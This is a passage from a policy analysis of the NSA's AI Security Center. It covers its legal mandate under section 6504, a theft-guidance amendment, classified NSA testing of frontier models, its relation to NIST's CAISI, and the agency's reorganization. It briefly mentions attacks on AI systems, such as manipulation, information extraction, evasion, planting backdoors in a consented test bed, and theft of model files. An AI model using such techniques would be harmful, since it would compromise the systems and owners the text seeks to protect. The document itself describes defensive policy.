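The case supports only part of Nakasone's warning. Documents about chips are valuable, but they are not a trained model, and Ding did not tamper with any AI system. NSA now makes a stronger claim about such tampering than Nakasone did. He predicted that adversaries "will begin" to exploit weaknesses in AI, while NSA's introduction to the center states that "our adversaries are using and testing tools" against AI systems but gives no example. The agency may have good reasons to keep examples secret, but without them outsiders have to take the claim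 on trust.

More recent warnings also concern what might happen. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nakasone, by then on the board of the AI developer OpenAI, said there was a "defender's window" because adversaries had not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure. He was warning about attacks carried out with AI rather than attacks on it, but he also cited figures that matter to any company guarding a model. In 2018 an intruder typically took hours to move from the first computer to others on the same network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes, which leaves little time to stop a thief from reaching the model files.

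A theft could also do more damage now. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reported that at least three AI companies had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption itself. This is a fear rather than a documented theft, but the work is far more dangerous than a competitor's chip designs.

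### What Congress decided

Congress wrote the center into law in December 2024. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel* (2024) describes the provision as formalizing the existing unit. The provision, section 6504 in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), requires the center to develop guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and to promote "secure artificial intelligence adoption practices" in national security systems and the defense industrial base.

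Section 6504 confirms the modest reading of Nakasone's speech, since it gives the center no power to supervise anyone's AI program or to give orders to an agency or a company. It also helps clarify the ambiguous "end goal" that Nakasone announced, because Congress told the center to promote secure practices rather than adoption for its own sake.

Oddly, neither duty mentions signals intelligence, the NSA's distinctive contribution. A third clause lets the director add other functions he considers appropriate, so the NSA can keep the intelligence task and enlarge the center considerably without going back to Congress. But section 6504 gives no reason why this work belongs at the NSA.

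An earlier, more ambitious Senate draft would have had the center run a subsidized test bed for researchers from companies and universities, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. With the owner's consent, a university team could have tried to plant a backdoor in a commercial model in a secure environment. The NSA could have restricted publication only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information.

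The test bed would have drawn on people outside the government, so it would have done more to ease the shortage of experts that Allen described than moving NSA staff into one office. The same draft would have required the center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at NIST. Congress left both provisions out of the final law, so section 6504 contains no rule for dividing the work between the two agencies.

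A year later Congress also required the center to develop guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states, in an amendment enacted on 18 December 2025 and recorded in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA director must identify which parts of the supply chain or the development process would help a foreign government most if its spies got into them. For example, the code used to train a model might help a rival more than the finished product. The director may work with companies and researchers, but only if they volunteer.

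The amendment brings the law closer to Nakasone's definition of AI security, which included theft from the start. It only partly addresses Uren's worry about insiders because it focuses on cybersecurity risks.

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that it said would "codify and expand" the center's role (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Committee approval alone does not make the bill law, and the announcement gives no details of the expansion.

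### The NSA and the civilian testers

NIST's institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. In principle, the two centers could divide the work, with CAISI testing what a model might help an attacker do and the AI Security Center advising on how to protect the model itself.

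An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a role in the first of those jobs. It called for a classified test of how useful an AI model would be to hackers. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were among the bodies that would help create the test, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The developer of such a model can then choose whether to let the government examine it before release.

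Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that only the second step is voluntary. The NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," Koopman wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The agency does not have to tell a developer the result. A secret label does a company little harm if it can decline the program and release its model anyway. But if officials then press the company to hold the model back, it cannot show that the test was wrong.

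Civilian testing may have become less open just as the government was setting up classified tests. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing the results of its model tests.

In practice the NSA may go further than the order suggests. According to VandeHei, it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but doesn't identify any of the models or explain what legal power, if any, the government used. The article doesn't mention the AI Security Center, so it provides no basis for attributing this work to the center.

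Critics in 2023 who feared that a spy agency would supervise AI were wrong about the powers of the unit Nakasone announced. But if VandeHei is right, three years later the wider NSA was doing something close to what they feared.

VandeHei also argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The center's early supporters did not make this argument. Unlike Allen's case for centralizing, it is a reason to choose the NSA in particular. But VandeHei gives no evidence for it, and CAISI's agreements with developers show that at least one other agency does some of this testing.

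The encryption episode is also the best available test of whether AI companies will confide in the NSA. The agency's work includes breaking codes, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told it and CAISI about research that might help break them. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies expected and published instructions for protecting systems, which is what a company would hope for from the agency's defensive side.

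But outsiders cannot know whether the NSA's codebreaking side also used the information. The companies' openness also doesn't prove that they trust the NSA, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to cooperate whether or not it trusts the agency.

### The center's home and its new name

Section 6504 requires the AI Security Center to be "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center", so Congress endorsed Nakasone's decision to put it there. Congress also defined the problem in cybersecurity terms. The section calls for guidance on techniques that undermine the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system, three properties that network defenders have long used to describe what they protect. The definition is broad enough to include evasion, the kind of attack that fits conventional cybersecurity least well.

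In September 2026 the NSA began a reorganization that put the arrangement in doubt. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers" devoted to China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. A former official expected the new centers to be fully operational by January.

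The plan separates AI from cybersecurity at the top of the agency, while the AI Security Center works on both. Moving it to the AI mission center could bring it closer to people who build and use models, but might take it away from the office that deals with defense contractors. Section 6504 of the law complicates a move because it places the AI Security Center within the Collaboration Center and does not provide for that office ceasing to exist.

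The NSA had apparently not moved the center out of the Collaboration Center by November, when the menu on its website still listed the center there (NSA, 2026). This is weak evidence, because an agency that is reorganizing may not update its website right away.

In remarks Otto reported in October, Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. The NSA's record gives some cause for caution. About a decade ago it tried to merge its offensive and defensive organizations, and Matishak writes that current and former officials think the attempt failed and left the agency more confused.

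By then the AI Security Center had also become the Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name came from President Trump's effort to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the rebrand as borrowing an existing term of art. Nextgov/FCW reported that the State Department ordered the wording used across its official communications. NIST's center changed its name too.

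NSA's description of the work has barely changed, although the new name uses a term that normally means a machine far more capable than any human, and so suggests a different job. Under the old name, NSA said the goal was to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other parts of the government. On the page with the new title, NSA still presents the work as an extension of secure software development.

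### What the center has produced

The center's most visible work is the advice it publishes. Its first unclassified guidance, published in 2024, covered how to deploy AI systems securely, according to Federal News Network. In October 2026 it and other agencies, including NIST's center, published general advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, a subject closer to AI safety than to protection from attack.

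These papers show that the center does at least part of what Nakasone promised, but they don't show whether its advice made anyone safer. Finding out would require comparing organizations before and after they adopted the advice.

The guidance on theft that Congress ordered in 2025 may be even harder to judge. The amendment sets no deadline and allows the director to publish "at unclassified or classified levels", so the NSA could meet the requirement with a document that most AI developers never see. A small company without cleared staff would get no help from a classified document, though secrecy would make sense for a list of the weak points that most interest foreign spies.

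In September 2024, Gen. Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone as NSA director, considered the center vital and thought it was producing benefits, Clark reported in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. Haugh said the agency could "provide value" by protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people used them properly. In the remarks Clark quotes, he did not mention an attack the center had stopped or a flaw it had helped to fix. Haugh was praising a unit of his own agency, and the Defense Department's news service published the story.

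Outsiders cannot easily weigh the results against the cost either. The 2024 law puts the detailed amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the president may publish only in narrow circumstances. Nakasone left the center's size open, and Section 6504 sets no budget or staffing level for it.

The shortage of experts that Allen wanted to manage through centralizing persists. According to figures Nakasone cited in October 2026, half of the government's national security workforce was over 50, only 10 percent was under 30, and 13.5 percent could retire immediately. He also said that private companies were competing for technical staff.

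Section 6504 requires the director to report to the congressional intelligence committees on the center's effectiveness only before closing it, which the law does not allow until at least December 2027. The law does not require the report to be published.
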